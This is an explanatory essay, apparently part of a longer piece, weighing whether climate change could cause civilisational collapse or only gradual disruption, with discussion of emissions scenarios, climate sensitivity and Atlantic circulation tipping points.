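# Does climate change threaten civilisation, or only cause gradual disruption?

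## What it would mean for climate change to threaten civilisation

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth and the accompanying changes in rainfall, sea level and extreme weather. Its main cause is burning coal, oil and gas, which adds heat-trapping carbon dioxide to the air. Almost no climate scientist disputes this, or that the harm grows as the temperature rises. But people who accept the same physics disagree widely about how severe the harm could become.

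The worst-case view is that climate change has a real chance of causing global societal collapse or human extinction. Prominent people have said things close to it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in 2022 that empty pledges had put humanity on track to "an unlivable world", and the broadcaster David Attenborough warned in 2018 of "the collapse of our civilizations". Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo quote both remarks in *Climate change and the threat to civilization* (2022) and point out that civilisation cannot exist in an unlivable place, so warnings like Guterres's, taken literally, are warnings of collapse.

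Others hold the gradual-disruption view that climate change will do serious, unequal and growing harm, but that this harm will not add up to the end of civilisation. A person can hold this view and still expect millions of deaths, most of them among people who did little to cause the warming.

Part of the disagreement is about words. When Guterres calls climate change an "existential threat", most listeners take him to mean a very grave danger. Scholars who study existential risk use the term more narrowly, for human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which urges scientists to study the worst cases, calls even the scholarly meaning "deeply ambiguous" because it depends on what one thinks humanity's future is for. The paper defines a series of more concrete outcomes instead.

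### Four claims that get mixed together

The term "climate catastrophe" covers at least four different claims. The first is that climate change could cause human extinction. The second is that it could cause global societal collapse, in which people survive but without working states, large cities or long-distance trade. The third is that it could cause mass death without collapse, in which a large share of humanity dies while governments and economies keep functioning. The fourth is that it could cause serious but gradual disruption, with more deaths, poverty and damage each decade than there would otherwise have been.

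Extinction would include the collapse of every society, but the claims are otherwise more independent than they look. If a few million people could survive in a much hotter world, climate change would not cause extinction, but it could still cause societies to collapse. Evidence that heatwaves already kill large numbers of people supports, on its own, only the claim of gradual disruption.

Kemp and colleagues' definitions cover most of these outcomes. The last column below applies their percentages to a world population of about 8.3 billion, the July 2026 figure in *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), a briefing from JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion, which makes no difference at this level of precision.

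| Term | Definition in Kemp and colleagues | People today |
|---|---|---|
| Societal collapse | Political fragmentation or state failure, with a fairly rapid, lasting and significant loss of capital and of the system's identity | No threshold |
| Global decimation | Loss of 10% or more of the world's people, plus severe disruption of critical global systems such as food | About 830 million |
| Global catastrophe | Loss of 25% of the world's people, plus the same disruption | About 2.1 billion |
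| Extinction threat | A plausible and significant contributor to the total risk of human extinction | No threshold |

A loss of 10% of the world's population would be more than twice the population of the United States, and a loss of 25% would exceed the populations of India and the United States combined. The losses also have to fall within "years or decades" and come with a breakdown in something like the food system, so an epidemic that killed a quarter of humanity but left harvests and trade intact would not strictly qualify. Kemp and colleagues admit that the cut-offs are partly arbitrary. They chose 10% to mark a loss with some precedent and 25% to mark one without, and ask readers to treat both as rules of thumb.

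Under the entry for extinction threat, climate change qualifies if it adds noticeably to the total risk of extinction from all causes, perhaps by making a nuclear war more likely. This does not imply that warming could kill everyone by itself, or even that the total risk is large, though a reader who sees the phrase "extinction threat" in a headline will probably assume both.

### How far a collapse could spread

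Steel and colleagues consider a civilisation to have collapsed when it can no longer keep people secure, uphold the rule of law and provide basic necessities such as food and water. They describe three scenarios of increasing severity.

In a *local collapse*, civilisation fails in particular vulnerable places but largely adapts elsewhere. In the *broken world*, a name borrowed from the philosopher Tim Mulgan, cities and sometimes whole countries have failed across much of the globe. Some large cities and national governments remain, but they struggle with persistent shortages of food and water. In a *global collapse*, people have almost entirely abandoned every large urban area, no working nation state is left, and the world's population has fallen significantly.

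Steel and colleagues see the scenarios as possible stages of one process. Local failures spread and weaken the places that are still functioning, and further climate damage then causes those to collapse too. This could take a century or more, so the people living through a global collapse might not experience it as sudden. Steel and colleagues call any account of how local failures grow into a worldwide one "somewhat speculative", because the collapses that historians and archaeologists have studied were all local.

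Many people who hold the gradual-disruption view would accept that climate change might help to bring down a few fragile states or make some low-lying islands unlivable. Steel and colleagues note that the Maldives might regard 1.5 °C of warming as an intolerable risk of collapse, while Canada does not. If "threatening civilisation" includes local collapse, the two sides may largely agree. They disagree about the broken world and global collapse scenarios.

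The two papers also differ on whether a loss must last to count as collapse. Kemp and colleagues require it to be enduring, but Steel and colleagues set no minimum duration. A country that loses control of its territory for five years and then recovers has therefore collapsed by Steel and colleagues' definition, but probably not by Kemp and colleagues'.

### Testing the definitions on real disasters

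The Black Death, an epidemic of plague, killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351. Within Europe, that is well past the 25% mark. Yet kings went on collecting taxes, the Church kept its lands, and England and France, which had been at war when the plague arrived, were fighting again within a decade. It is hard to call this a collapse under either definition. The toll outside Europe is too uncertain to say what share of all humanity died, though the Black Death is an obvious candidate for a precedent at the 10% level.

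The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 50 million people (estimates range from under 20 million to 100 million), or roughly 3% of a world population of about 1.8 billion. The same share of today's population would be some 230 million people, about three times the toll of the Second World War but still far short of global decimation. An outcome can therefore fall below every threshold in the table and still kill more people than anything in the past century.

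The Second World War is a harder case. It killed 70 to 85 million people, again around 3% of the world. Poland lost about a sixth of its population and, for more than five years, control of its own territory. In 1945 the German state could not feed or protect its people, which is a collapse as Steel and colleagues define it. But West Germany and Japan were among the world's largest economies within about twenty-five years, so it is doubtful that they suffered the enduring loss that Kemp and colleagues look for. Whether civilisation collapsed in central Europe in 1945 depends almost entirely on how long after the war one makes the judgement.

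A failed state shows the reverse pattern. Somalia's central government fell in 1991, and for years no government with national reach replaced it. By most definitions that is a lasting societal collapse, yet the country's population has more than doubled since then, and the effect on the world economy was slight. Steel and colleagues give Syria as a possible case of local collapse with a climate component. They cite modelling which found that human-caused warming had made the kind of drought that preceded the civil war more than twice as likely. They add that existing political conflict and incompetent government may also have been crucial, and that the harm spread to Europe, where the flow of refugees fed right-wing populism.

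Mass death does not by itself end a civilisation, and one society can collapse while the rest of the world goes on. This gives some support to the gradual-disruption view, though I would not rely too heavily on the comparison.

After plague, influenza and war ended, the survivors went back to the same fields under the same climate, but warming lasts for centuries after emissions stop. Modern societies also depend on one another far more than medieval ones did. Kemp and colleagues observe that global food and transport networks can cushion a local disaster, but that networks with a few dominant hubs introduce their own fragility.

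### Direct and indirect risk

Greenhouse gas emissions could threaten a society through several steps. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that people emitted 56.8 billion tonnes of these gases in 2024, counting each gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with a comparable warming effect. The gases build up in the air and warm the planet. The warming changes the weather, the sea and harvests, and people respond by building sea walls, moving, banning food exports, fighting or cutting their emissions. Each step adds uncertainty, and people's response is the hardest to predict because it depends on politics.

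Direct risk is harm from heat, rising seas or crop loss itself, while indirect risk is harm from something these help to cause, such as a war, a state failure or a financial crisis. A farmer who dies of heatstroke is a direct casualty. It is much less clear how much climate change is to blame when a civilian dies in a war that drought made more likely, which makes that civilian an indirect casualty.

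Steel and colleagues group the possible mechanisms of collapse in a similar way. Direct impacts could undermine farming and water supplies. Climate damage could also set off political conflict that leaves a society less able to adapt, which makes later damage worse. They call this cycle a socio-climate feedback. Or warming could weaken societies until an outside shock, such as a pandemic, makes them collapse. Kemp and colleagues describe a related idea, *latent risk*, which is a danger that stays dormant until conditions worsen. For example, a world that can cope with poor harvests in peacetime might not cope with them after a nuclear war.

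Temperature alone cannot settle whether climate change threatens civilisation. Kemp and colleagues treat any risk as the product of four things: the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how they and others respond. In one of their examples, a cyclone knocks out the electricity supply and a heatwave follows. The same heatwave would kill far fewer people in a city whose air conditioning still worked.

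Much of the argument for the worst-case view rests on indirect risk. Steel and colleagues report that past collapses usually had several causes and rarely came from climate alone. They conclude that climate damage a civilisation might otherwise survive could destroy it if its politics failed at the same time. The same evidence also allows a more hopeful reading, because it suggests that much depends on human choices. Steel and colleagues mention coastal cities where people responded to sinking land by building sea defences instead of leaving, and they want researchers to study such successes alongside the failures.

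### How warm the world is now

Most of the figures in this debate come from, or follow the methods of, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988. Its volunteer scientists assess published research and summarise it for governments. The IPCC does not run its own experiments. Its sixth assessment came out between 2021 and 2023, and Forster and colleagues expect the seventh around 2028. The IPCC has written little about collapse, and people disagree about whether that is a serious gap.

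A "2 °C world" is one whose average surface temperature, over land and sea and through all seasons, is 2 °C above the average for 1850 to 1900, a period used to represent the climate before heavy industry. Warming varies widely around this average, since land warms faster than ocean and the Arctic faster than almost anywhere else. Two degrees is also a larger change than it sounds. According to Kemp and colleagues, the Earth has not sustained temperatures more than 2 °C above the pre-industrial level for over 2.6 million years.

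November 2026 was the first month on record with warming above 2 °C, at 2.05 °C, according to Agence France-Presse's calculation from European data in The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026). Long-term warming is lower. The IPCC measures it as a 20-year average, which now stands at around 1.4 to 1.5 °C, as the climate scientist Hausfather explains in *The first month above 2C* (2026). Most of the rest of November's warming came from a very strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide for a year or so. Warming averaged about 1.47 °C from January to September, before the El Niño neared its peak, according to the *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) from the WMO, the UN's weather agency.

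Forster and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming was 1.37 °C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27 °C a decade, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.4 °C a decade. Hausfather calculates that the 20-year average warming will reach 2 °C between 2043 and 2047 if recent rates continue.

Kemp and colleagues define "extreme climate change" as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100. They chose this threshold partly because it is well above the targets governments have agreed, and partly because the risk of self-reinforcing warming and the uncertainty about impacts are much greater at that level. The definition doesn't specify the consequences. Kemp and colleagues think catastrophe could begin at lower levels of warming if societies are fragile enough, while someone who expects gradual disruption may think civilisation would survive 3 °C. At the rate Forster and colleagues measured, human-caused warming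 would reach 3 °C in the mid-2080s, but this assumes the rate stays constant for sixty years, which depends heavily on how much fossil fuel people burn.

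## How hot the worst case is

People in this debate use "worst case" in three ways, often without noticing the switch. Some mean the highest emissions that humanity might produce. Others mean the strongest warming that a given amount of emissions might cause, because nobody knows exactly how sensitive the climate is. Others mean the most damage that a given temperature might do to harvests, cities and governments. Any one of these could happen without the other two. If the climate is very sensitive, the temperature could reach 4 °C even if emissions fall fairly soon. Or warming could stop at 2.5 °C and societies could cope far worse than expected.

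Only the emissions and the climate's response decide how hot it gets, and much of the quarrel about them concerns a single scenario.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate scientists cannot predict how much coal, oil and gas people will burn, so they run their models on assumed paths of future greenhouse gas emissions, called scenarios. For about fifteen years the best known of these was RCP8.5. RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100 compared with pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre.

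In *RCP 8.5*, Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) built the scenario of that name from an older one called A2r. They assumed a large population, slow income growth, modest technical progress and no climate policy, then used a computer model to calculate the cheapest way to supply that world with energy up to 2100. In the resulting scenario, the world burns about 6.5 times as much coal in 2100 as it did in 2019, according to Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*.

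The scientists who selected RCP8.5 knew it was extreme. About nine in ten of the published scenarios without climate policy had less warming than RCP8.5. Full climate models take a lot of computing time to run, so the scientists wanted a handful of scenarios that were far apart. The effect of greenhouse gases is also easier to distinguish from natural variation in a very hot scenario.

RCP8.5 came to be known as "business as usual" partly because of one careless phrase. Riahi and colleagues called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning the upper end of a range of such scenarios, and other scientists dropped the qualification. Riahi later told Hausfather that the wording should have been clearer. The design of the set also made the mistake easy to make, because RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without any climate policy and so was the obvious one to compare the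 others with. The social and economic storylines that would have supplied alternatives came out in 2017, about five years late. By then hundreds of papers had presented RCP8.5 as what would happen without climate policy.

Its successor, SSP5-8.5, reaches the same heating under different assumptions. The population peaks in mid-century and then shrinks, but people become very rich and run their economies on fossil fuels. This is the only one of the five new storylines that can produce emissions so high. Experts still disagreed about how likely such emissions were. Hausfather mentions a survey in which energy specialists gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance in a world without climate policy, and a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus that put the chance of exceeding it at 35%.

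### Why the designers dropped it

Every six or seven years, climate modelling groups around the world run the same scenarios through their models and compare the results. The current round is the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP7). Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out its seven scenarios in April 2026 in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They left out anything like SSP5-8.5 because they judged that emissions on that scale "have become implausible", given the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent course of emissions.

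"Implausible" is a weaker claim than it sounds. Van Vuuren and colleagues call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is not negligible, but they describe this as a subjective judgement, give no probabilities, and accept that the real future might fall outside their range. In *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* (Harvey, 2026), van Vuuren, who heads the committee, says that the retirement had not been a given and that some of the scientists involved had expected a more extreme top scenario.

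The new top scenario, High, has emissions as high as the committee thought plausible. In it, governments abandon their climate policies, nationalism and trade barriers return, and renewable energy stops getting cheaper, perhaps because the minerals for batteries and wind turbines become scarce. The modelling teams found that a rich, fossil-fuelled world and a poor, divided one produced similar emissions. They chose the divided world because people there would find it harder to adapt, which also makes High fairly well suited to studying the risk of collapse.

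The High scenario is hard to reconcile with a mid-century collapse. All seven scenarios deliberately leave out the effects of climate change on the economy, because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate those effects and would otherwise count them twice. Van Vuuren and colleagues concede that the omission matters most in the hottest scenarios. In High, the world emits about a third more in 2100 than it does today, which requires an economy that has not collapsed. If warming brought down industrial society in 2070, emissions would fall too, and the temperature in 2100 would be lower than the scenario shows. But a society could still collapse from the warming it had already caused.

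### The temperatures in the new scenarios

The full climate models are still running. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), an analysis for Carbon Brief, puts the old and new scenarios through the same simple model, FaIR. This model is quick enough to run 841 times with different settings for how the climate responds, all consistent with the warming observed so far. The ranges below cover the middle 90% of those runs.

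| Scenario | Net carbon dioxide, 2024 to 2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (previous round) | about 7,600 | about 4.7 °C |
| SSP3-7.0 (previous round) | 5,140 | 3.7 °C |
| High | 3,820 | 3.3 °C (2.6 to 4.4) |
| Medium | 2,814 | 2.9 °C (2.2 to 3.9) |
| Low | 673 | 1.8 °C (1.3 to 2.7) |
| Very Low | 310 | 1.6 °C (1.1 to 2.5) |

The Medium scenario assumes that the climate policies in force in 2025 stay unchanged. It excludes promises that governments have not yet turned into policy, and its designers warn against treating it as the most likely outcome.

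Most of the difference in warming (right-hand column) comes from the difference in emissions (middle column). By the IPCC's rule of thumb, each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45 °C. The 7,600 billion tonnes in SSP5-8.5 would therefore add about 3.4 °C to the roughly 1.4 °C that people have already caused. The total, about 4.8 °C, is close to the model's result. Halving the emissions accounts for most of the difference between the old worst case and the new one.

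The gap between RCP8.5 and Medium is about 1.7 °C. Nobody can say exactly how much of that is real progress, because nobody knows what would have happened without wind farms, electric cars and climate laws. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, estimates it by averaging the published scenarios without new climate policy, which gives about 3.5 °C in 2100. As a check, it cites projections from before the Paris climate agreement of 2015, which were 3.5 °C from the International Energy Agency and 3.6 °C from the research group Climate Action Tracker. The paper's figure for Medium, from a draft version, was 2.8 °C, so policy and technology may have removed about 0.7 °C of warming, while the remaining 1 °C was never likely.

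The year 2100 is also a rather arbitrary cutoff. A child born today could easily be alive then, and temperatures are still rising at that point under both High and Medium. In Hausfather's runs, warming under Medium passes 2 °C around 2050 and 3 °C around 2110. The chance of exceeding 4 °C is about 3% by 2100, 25% by 2150, and eventually about 50% if emissions continue. Under High, warming passes 3 °C in the 2080s. By 2150 the chance of exceeding 4 °C is around 60%, and about a fifth of the runs reach 5 °C.

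Reports earlier in the year, based on drafts, gave higher warming for the new top scenario, High. Harvey reported in June that it would reach about 5 °C by 2150, fifty years later than the old top scenario, and Hausfather and colleagues had said much the same in May. The final version of High has about a fifth less carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, according to Pielke's *The Retreat Continues* (2026). Most runs now stay below 5 °C in 2150, so in those runs the delay is longer than fifty years.

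### How much there is to burn

Fossil fuels are finite, which limits how much warming they can cause. The limit depends on whether one counts reserves or resources. Reserves are known deposits that companies can extract at today's prices with today's technology. Resources also include deposits that nobody has found, or that would cost too much to extract.

The coal use in RCP8.5 looked doubtful on these grounds long before the retirement. The scenario even assumed that people would turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil ran short. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal*, traced this reliance on coal to forecasts based on the total amount in the ground, which had tilted energy scenarios towards coal since the 1970s. After correcting for this, they judged scenarios like RCP8.5 "exceptionally unlikely".

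Van Vuuren and colleagues say that the High scenario also burns considerably more than all known fossil fuel reserves, though considerably less than the total resources. If people burned every known reserve by 2100 and found no more, they would therefore emit less than in High, and the central estimate of warming in 2100 would be below 3.3 °C, which gives some support to the gradual-disruption view.

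This limit is soft, however, because reserves grow when prices rise or technology improves, as they did when American companies learned to extract oil and gas from shale. The resources are large enough that burning them could make the planet much hotter over several centuries. A limit on what people can burn also doesn't restrict how strongly the climate responds, or how much carbon thawing soils might release as the planet warms.

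### How strongly the climate responds

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Each further doubling adds about the same amount again, so the relationship can be written in one line:

warming = sensitivity × log₂(CO₂ ÷ 280)

Here CO₂ is the concentration in parts per million, and 280 is roughly the pre-industrial level. The logarithm gives the number of doublings. At 560 parts per million, CO₂ has doubled once, so the warming equals the sensitivity, whether that is 3 °C or 4.5 °C. At 1,200 parts per million, it has doubled 2.1 times.

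| Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Doublings | Sensitivity 3 °C | Sensitivity 4.5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 1.0 | 3.0 °C | 4.5 °C |
| 700 | 1.3 | 4.0 °C | 5.9 °C |
| 1,200 | 2.1 | 6.3 °C | 9.4 °C |

The bottom row, which would be a terrifying planet, belongs to the retired scenario, in which carbon dioxide approached 1,200 parts per million in 2100. The middle row is closer to the High scenario. If slightly more than half of the carbon dioxide emitted in that scenario stays in the air, the concentration reaches very roughly 700 parts per million by the end of the century.

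Even so, the temperatures in the table are higher than the model results for 2100, because the formula gives the warming after the oceans have finished warming, which takes centuries. Water stores a great deal of heat, and the deep ocean mixes slowly with the surface, so the sea keeps the air below its eventual temperature for a long time. Scientists measure the faster part of the response as the *transient climate response*, which is the warming when carbon dioxide, rising by 1% a year, has doubled after about 70 years. The IPCC's best estimate is 1.8 °C, so about two fifths of the eventual 3 °C is still to come at that point. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* that the transient response depends on the sensitivity, on how fast the ocean takes up heat, and on which parts of the sea surface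 warm first.

The delayed warming is not inevitable. It would arrive in full only if the carbon dioxide concentration stayed fixed for centuries, which would require continued emissions. If emissions stopped, oceans and plants would keep absorbing carbon dioxide, and the falling concentration would roughly cancel the delayed warming.

The IPCC's best estimate of the sensitivity is 3 °C. It considers 2.5 to 4 °C likely (at least a two-in-three chance) and 2 to 5 °C very likely (at least nine in ten). Kemp and colleagues, in *Climate Endgame*, put the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C at 18%, which is hard to reconcile with those ranges. If the remaining probability splits evenly between the two ends, the chance of exceeding 4 °C is about 17% and the chance of exceeding 5 °C is 5%, so the chance of exceeding 4.5 °C should be near 10%. The IPCC does not say how the remainder splits, so its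 ranges don't rule out 18%. But Hausfather's 841 runs, which match the IPCC's assessment, have a middle value of 3 °C and a 90% range of 2.0 to 5.1 °C, which also implies about 10%.

One in ten is still a large chance of something so dangerous. An airline with those odds would have no passengers.

### Whether the response is stronger than it looked

The IPCC's range rests partly on the observed record. Models that simulate fast warming in the past also tend to project fast warming in the future, so scientists compare each model's past warming with observations and distrust those that warmed too much. This test is imperfect because the observed record also reflects natural swings. If the Pacific happened to be in a cool phase, the climate would have seemed less sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is.

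In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, a preprint from March 2026, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues think that natural cooling hid some of the warming. They trained a statistical model to recognise the natural part of each year's temperature from the pattern of warm and cool regions, and then subtracted it. They found that estimates of the transient response based on data up to 2014 were about 0.3 °C too low. Natural cooling explained about 0.2 °C of that, and adding the hot years up to 2024 explained the rest.

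Gyuleva and colleagues also used satellite measurements of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it sends back to space. In faster-warming models, the planet absorbs more sunlight as ice and clouds shrink, and radiates more heat because it is warmer. These changes largely cancel, so the net change is a poor guide to how fast a model warms, but the size of each one separates fast-warming models from slow ones. The satellite evidence gave a best estimate of 2.4 °C for the transient response, well above what temperatures alone suggested. They combined both kinds of evidence and proposed a range of 1.9 to 2.6 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.2 to 2.4 °C.

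IntelliNews reported this under the headline *The world is on track to warm 25% more*. The middle of the new range is 25% above the IPCC's best estimate, but this would add roughly 0.4 °C to Medium's 2.9 °C, rather than raise it to 3.6 °C. About 1.4 °C of that warming has already happened, so only the remaining warming would scale up.

The case for the higher range is suggestive. Removing the natural swings did not, by itself, bring the temperature and satellite evidence together. They came closer only when both covered the same recent years, from 2001 to 2024, and even then only one family of models matched both. Gyuleva and colleagues say that a more cautious statistical choice would lower the top of their range to 2.3 °C, and that a fault shared by all the models could make their result wrong. Still, the bottom of their range is above the IPCC's best estimate. If they are right, the temperatures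 in Hausfather's runs are too low, because FaIR's settings follow the older assessment.

The other unknown is how much of the emitted carbon will stay in the air. Land and sea currently absorb about half, and they may absorb a smaller share as they warm. Hausfather (2026) argues in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk* that these two uncertainties together could turn an expected warming of just under 3 °C into 4 °C.

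### Implausible emissions, plausible temperatures

In *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, Dessler (2026) uses this uncertainty to defend the old scenarios. Dessler, a climate scientist, was objecting to a US government plan to remove them from the National Climate Assessment. Dessler grants that the emissions in RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 may be implausible, but argues that the scenarios should be judged by whether their temperatures are plausible, because people and crops respond to the temperature, whatever mixture of emissions and climate sensitivity produced it.

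Dessler ran the climate model FaIR with 841 settings under SSP2-4.5, a middle scenario roughly comparable to Medium, and compared the results with SSP5-8.5, an extreme scenario. In 0.5% of the SSP2-4.5 runs, warming at the end of the century exceeded the SSP5-8.5 median of around 4 °C. All the settings fit the warming observed so far, so nobody can rule out that the real climate resembles one of these hotter runs.

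This is sound within limits, but 0.5% of 841 is about four runs. Whether a one-in-200 chance makes a temperature "plausible" is a subjective judgement that also depends on what is at stake. Engineers design dams for much rarer floods. Jennifer Morris, an energy modeller at MIT, made a similar comparison to Harvey: people buy insurance against the worst outcomes, whether or not they expect them. Dessler's conclusion is also stronger over a longer period, because the chance of passing 4 °C under Medium rises to one in four by 2150.

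A sceptic might object that studying an unlucky response to ordinary emissions shouldn't require a scenario with an impossible quantity of coal. Dessler accepts that scientists could instead study the most sensitive models under a middle scenario. Few have done so, while the literature on RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 is huge. That is a good reason to keep using the old results for now, but not to produce more of them.

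Pielke, a science-policy scholar and long-standing critic of RCP8.5, sees that same literature as the problem. He estimates that tens of thousands of studies rely on the implausible scenarios and need to be carefully reconsidered. A paper that uses SSP5-8.5 to project harvests in 2100 "without climate policy" describes a world nearly 2 °C hotter than current policies imply, so it also overstates any benefit of cutting emissions. Pielke suggests that researchers use the range from current policies to somewhat stronger ones, about 2.3 to 3 °C in 2100, as their new reference point, and warns them not to use High as one.

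Van Vuuren and colleagues call emissions at the level of SSP5-8.5 implausible. SSP3-7.0 also lies above their new range, but they don't call it implausible, so Pielke slightly overstates their position when he says they do. Not everyone misused the scenarios. Dessler checked all 113 mentions of them in the latest National Climate Assessment and found none that called them business as usual.

Dessler and Pielke disagree less about the climate than about what to do with the old studies. Whether a study's findings are still usable depends on how it reports them. A finding about what happens at 4 °C still holds if the scenario behind it is retired, but a finding about what happens in 2100 may not. Some findings fall in between, because the effects of 4 °C can also depend on when and how the world reaches it. A society that reaches 4 °C in 2150 has had fifty more years to build sea walls and breed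 new crops than one that reaches it in 2100. If the world reaches 4 °C because the climate is highly sensitive, rather than because people burned more coal, the air also contains less carbon dioxide. Since carbon dioxide helps many plants grow, crops then benefit less.

Scientists will still need simulations of very hot worlds. *Certainties and Uncertainties*, a newsletter essay by a researcher who had earlier argued for keeping such simulations, says they can get them by continuing to use RCP8.5 or by running more realistic scenarios past 2100. The CMIP7 designers have chosen to run their scenarios to 2150.

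## Tipping points and runaway warming

The warming projections discussed so far assume that the climate responds fairly smoothly, so that a little more carbon dioxide brings a little more heat. Much of the worst-case view depends on the fear that at some point it won't. People who voice this fear often use "feedback", "tipping point", "cascade" and "runaway" interchangeably, although feedbacks operate every day and humans probably couldn't cause a true runaway greenhouse.

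### Four different things

A *feedback* is an effect of warming that causes more warming, or less. Warm air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and this happens within weeks. Melting sea ice uncovers dark water that absorbs more sunlight, which takes years or decades. Neither has to get out of control. A doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed. Suppose that each degree of warming then brings another 0.6 °C through feedbacks. The 1.2 °C adds 0.72 °C, which adds 0.43 °C, and so on in shrinking steps:

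total warming = initial warming ÷ (1 − f) = 1.2 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 3 °C

Here f is the extra warming that feedbacks add for each degree of warming. The total is the IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, which already includes strong feedbacks. Each step of warming is smaller than the last unless f reaches 1.

A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which feedback within one part of the climate system is strong enough to drive change there on its own, even though the planet's temperature as a whole remains stable. Such changes are hard to reverse, and their speed varies widely. A coral reef can die in a few hot summers, while an ocean current takes about a century to wind down and an ice sheet takes many centuries to melt.

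In a *tipping cascade*, one such change pushes another part of the system over its own threshold. For example, if a change in ocean currents shifted the tropical rains, the Amazon forest might die back and release its carbon. Several of the links are slow, so a full cascade would take centuries or longer.

In a *runaway greenhouse*, warming evaporates the oceans, the vapour traps more heat, and this continues over thousands of years until no liquid water is left. This may have happened on Venus.

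John Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), which reaches a conclusion close to the gradual-disruption view, identifies three tipping points as the most worrying: a shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and the loss of low clouds.

### How the Atlantic circulation could shut down

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty surface water north from the tropics. In the far north, the water loses heat to the air, becomes dense enough to sink, and flows back south thousands of metres down.

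The sinking depends on salt, because salty water is heavier. Warming, heavier rain and melting ice all make the northern surface water lighter, so less of it sinks and the circulation slows. A slower circulation brings less salt from the tropics, which makes the northern water lighter still. The oceanographer Henry Stommel used a simple model in 1961 to show that such a system can have two stable states, one strong and one weak. Enough fresh water would push it into the weak state, and removing that water would not bring it straight back, as Keating explains in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?*

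Oceanographers measure the flow of the Atlantic overturning circulation in sverdrups (Sv), or millions of cubic metres of water per second. It is now about 17 Sv. Some oceanographers say the circulation has "collapsed" when the flow falls below a cut-off, often 6 Sv. Others mean that it has tipped, and will keep weakening whatever people do. These definitions can disagree, since a circulation at 12 Sv might already have tipped, while one at 5 Sv might recover as soon as the planet cooled.

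### How likely a shutdown is

Continuous measurements since 2004 show that the Atlantic Ocean circulation has weakened by roughly 1 Sv a decade. In June 2026, 61 experts discussed this at a workshop. According to *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026), they broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken, but also that twenty years of data are not enough to separate human influence from natural variation. They also agreed that statistical early-warning signals are not yet fit for real-world use, which undercuts a widely reported 2023 forecast, based on such signals, that the circulation would collapse between 2037 and 2109. They disagreed about whether realistic warming can push the circulation past a tipping point.

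Most climate simulations stop in 2100. *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse* (Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues, 2025) covers all the simulations from the last round of modelling that continue to 2300 or 2500.

| Emissions scenario | Extended models in which the circulation shut down | Estimated share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| Very high (SSP5-8.5) | 9 of 9 | 70% |
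| Middle (SSP2-4.5) | 1 of 2, and there in only 2 of 14 runs | 37% |
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 2 of 9 | 25% |

The last column is an extrapolation. In every extended run where the flow fell below about 10 Sv by 2100, it later shut down, so Drijfhout and colleagues assumed that shorter runs below 10 Sv would also shut down. The most alarming row is for a scenario that its designers have since judged implausible. The middle row is the closest to current policies, but it is based on two models from the same family. The 37% figure is a share of models and can't be read as the probability of a shutdown in the real ocean.

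Much then depends on whether the real circulation will fall below 10 Sv. climatetippingpoints.info's *News Explainer* (2026) compares two studies that use observations to correct the models, and they disagree. Portmann and colleagues expect a weakening of 43 to 59% by 2100 in the middle scenario, which would leave roughly 7 to 10 Sv. Bonan and colleagues expect a weakening of 18 to 43% (3 to 6 Sv) across all scenarios, which would leave 11 to 14 Sv. Channel 4 News misreported Portmann's central estimate, a 51% weakening, as a more than 50% chance that the circulation would slow catastrophically. Separately, the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf judges the chance of an eventual shutdown to be above 50%.

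Other work gives more reason for hope. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) examined simulations from 34 climate models in which the carbon dioxide in the air abruptly quadrupled. After 90 years the circulation had not stopped in any model, but it had weakened in all of them, by 54% on average, which would still be bad news. Winds around Antarctica keep drawing deep water up to the surface, and an equal amount has to sink somewhere else. Some of the sinking moved to the Pacific, but not enough to replace the sinking in the Atlantic. The shutdowns that Drijfhout and colleagues describe mostly come after 2100, so the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to.

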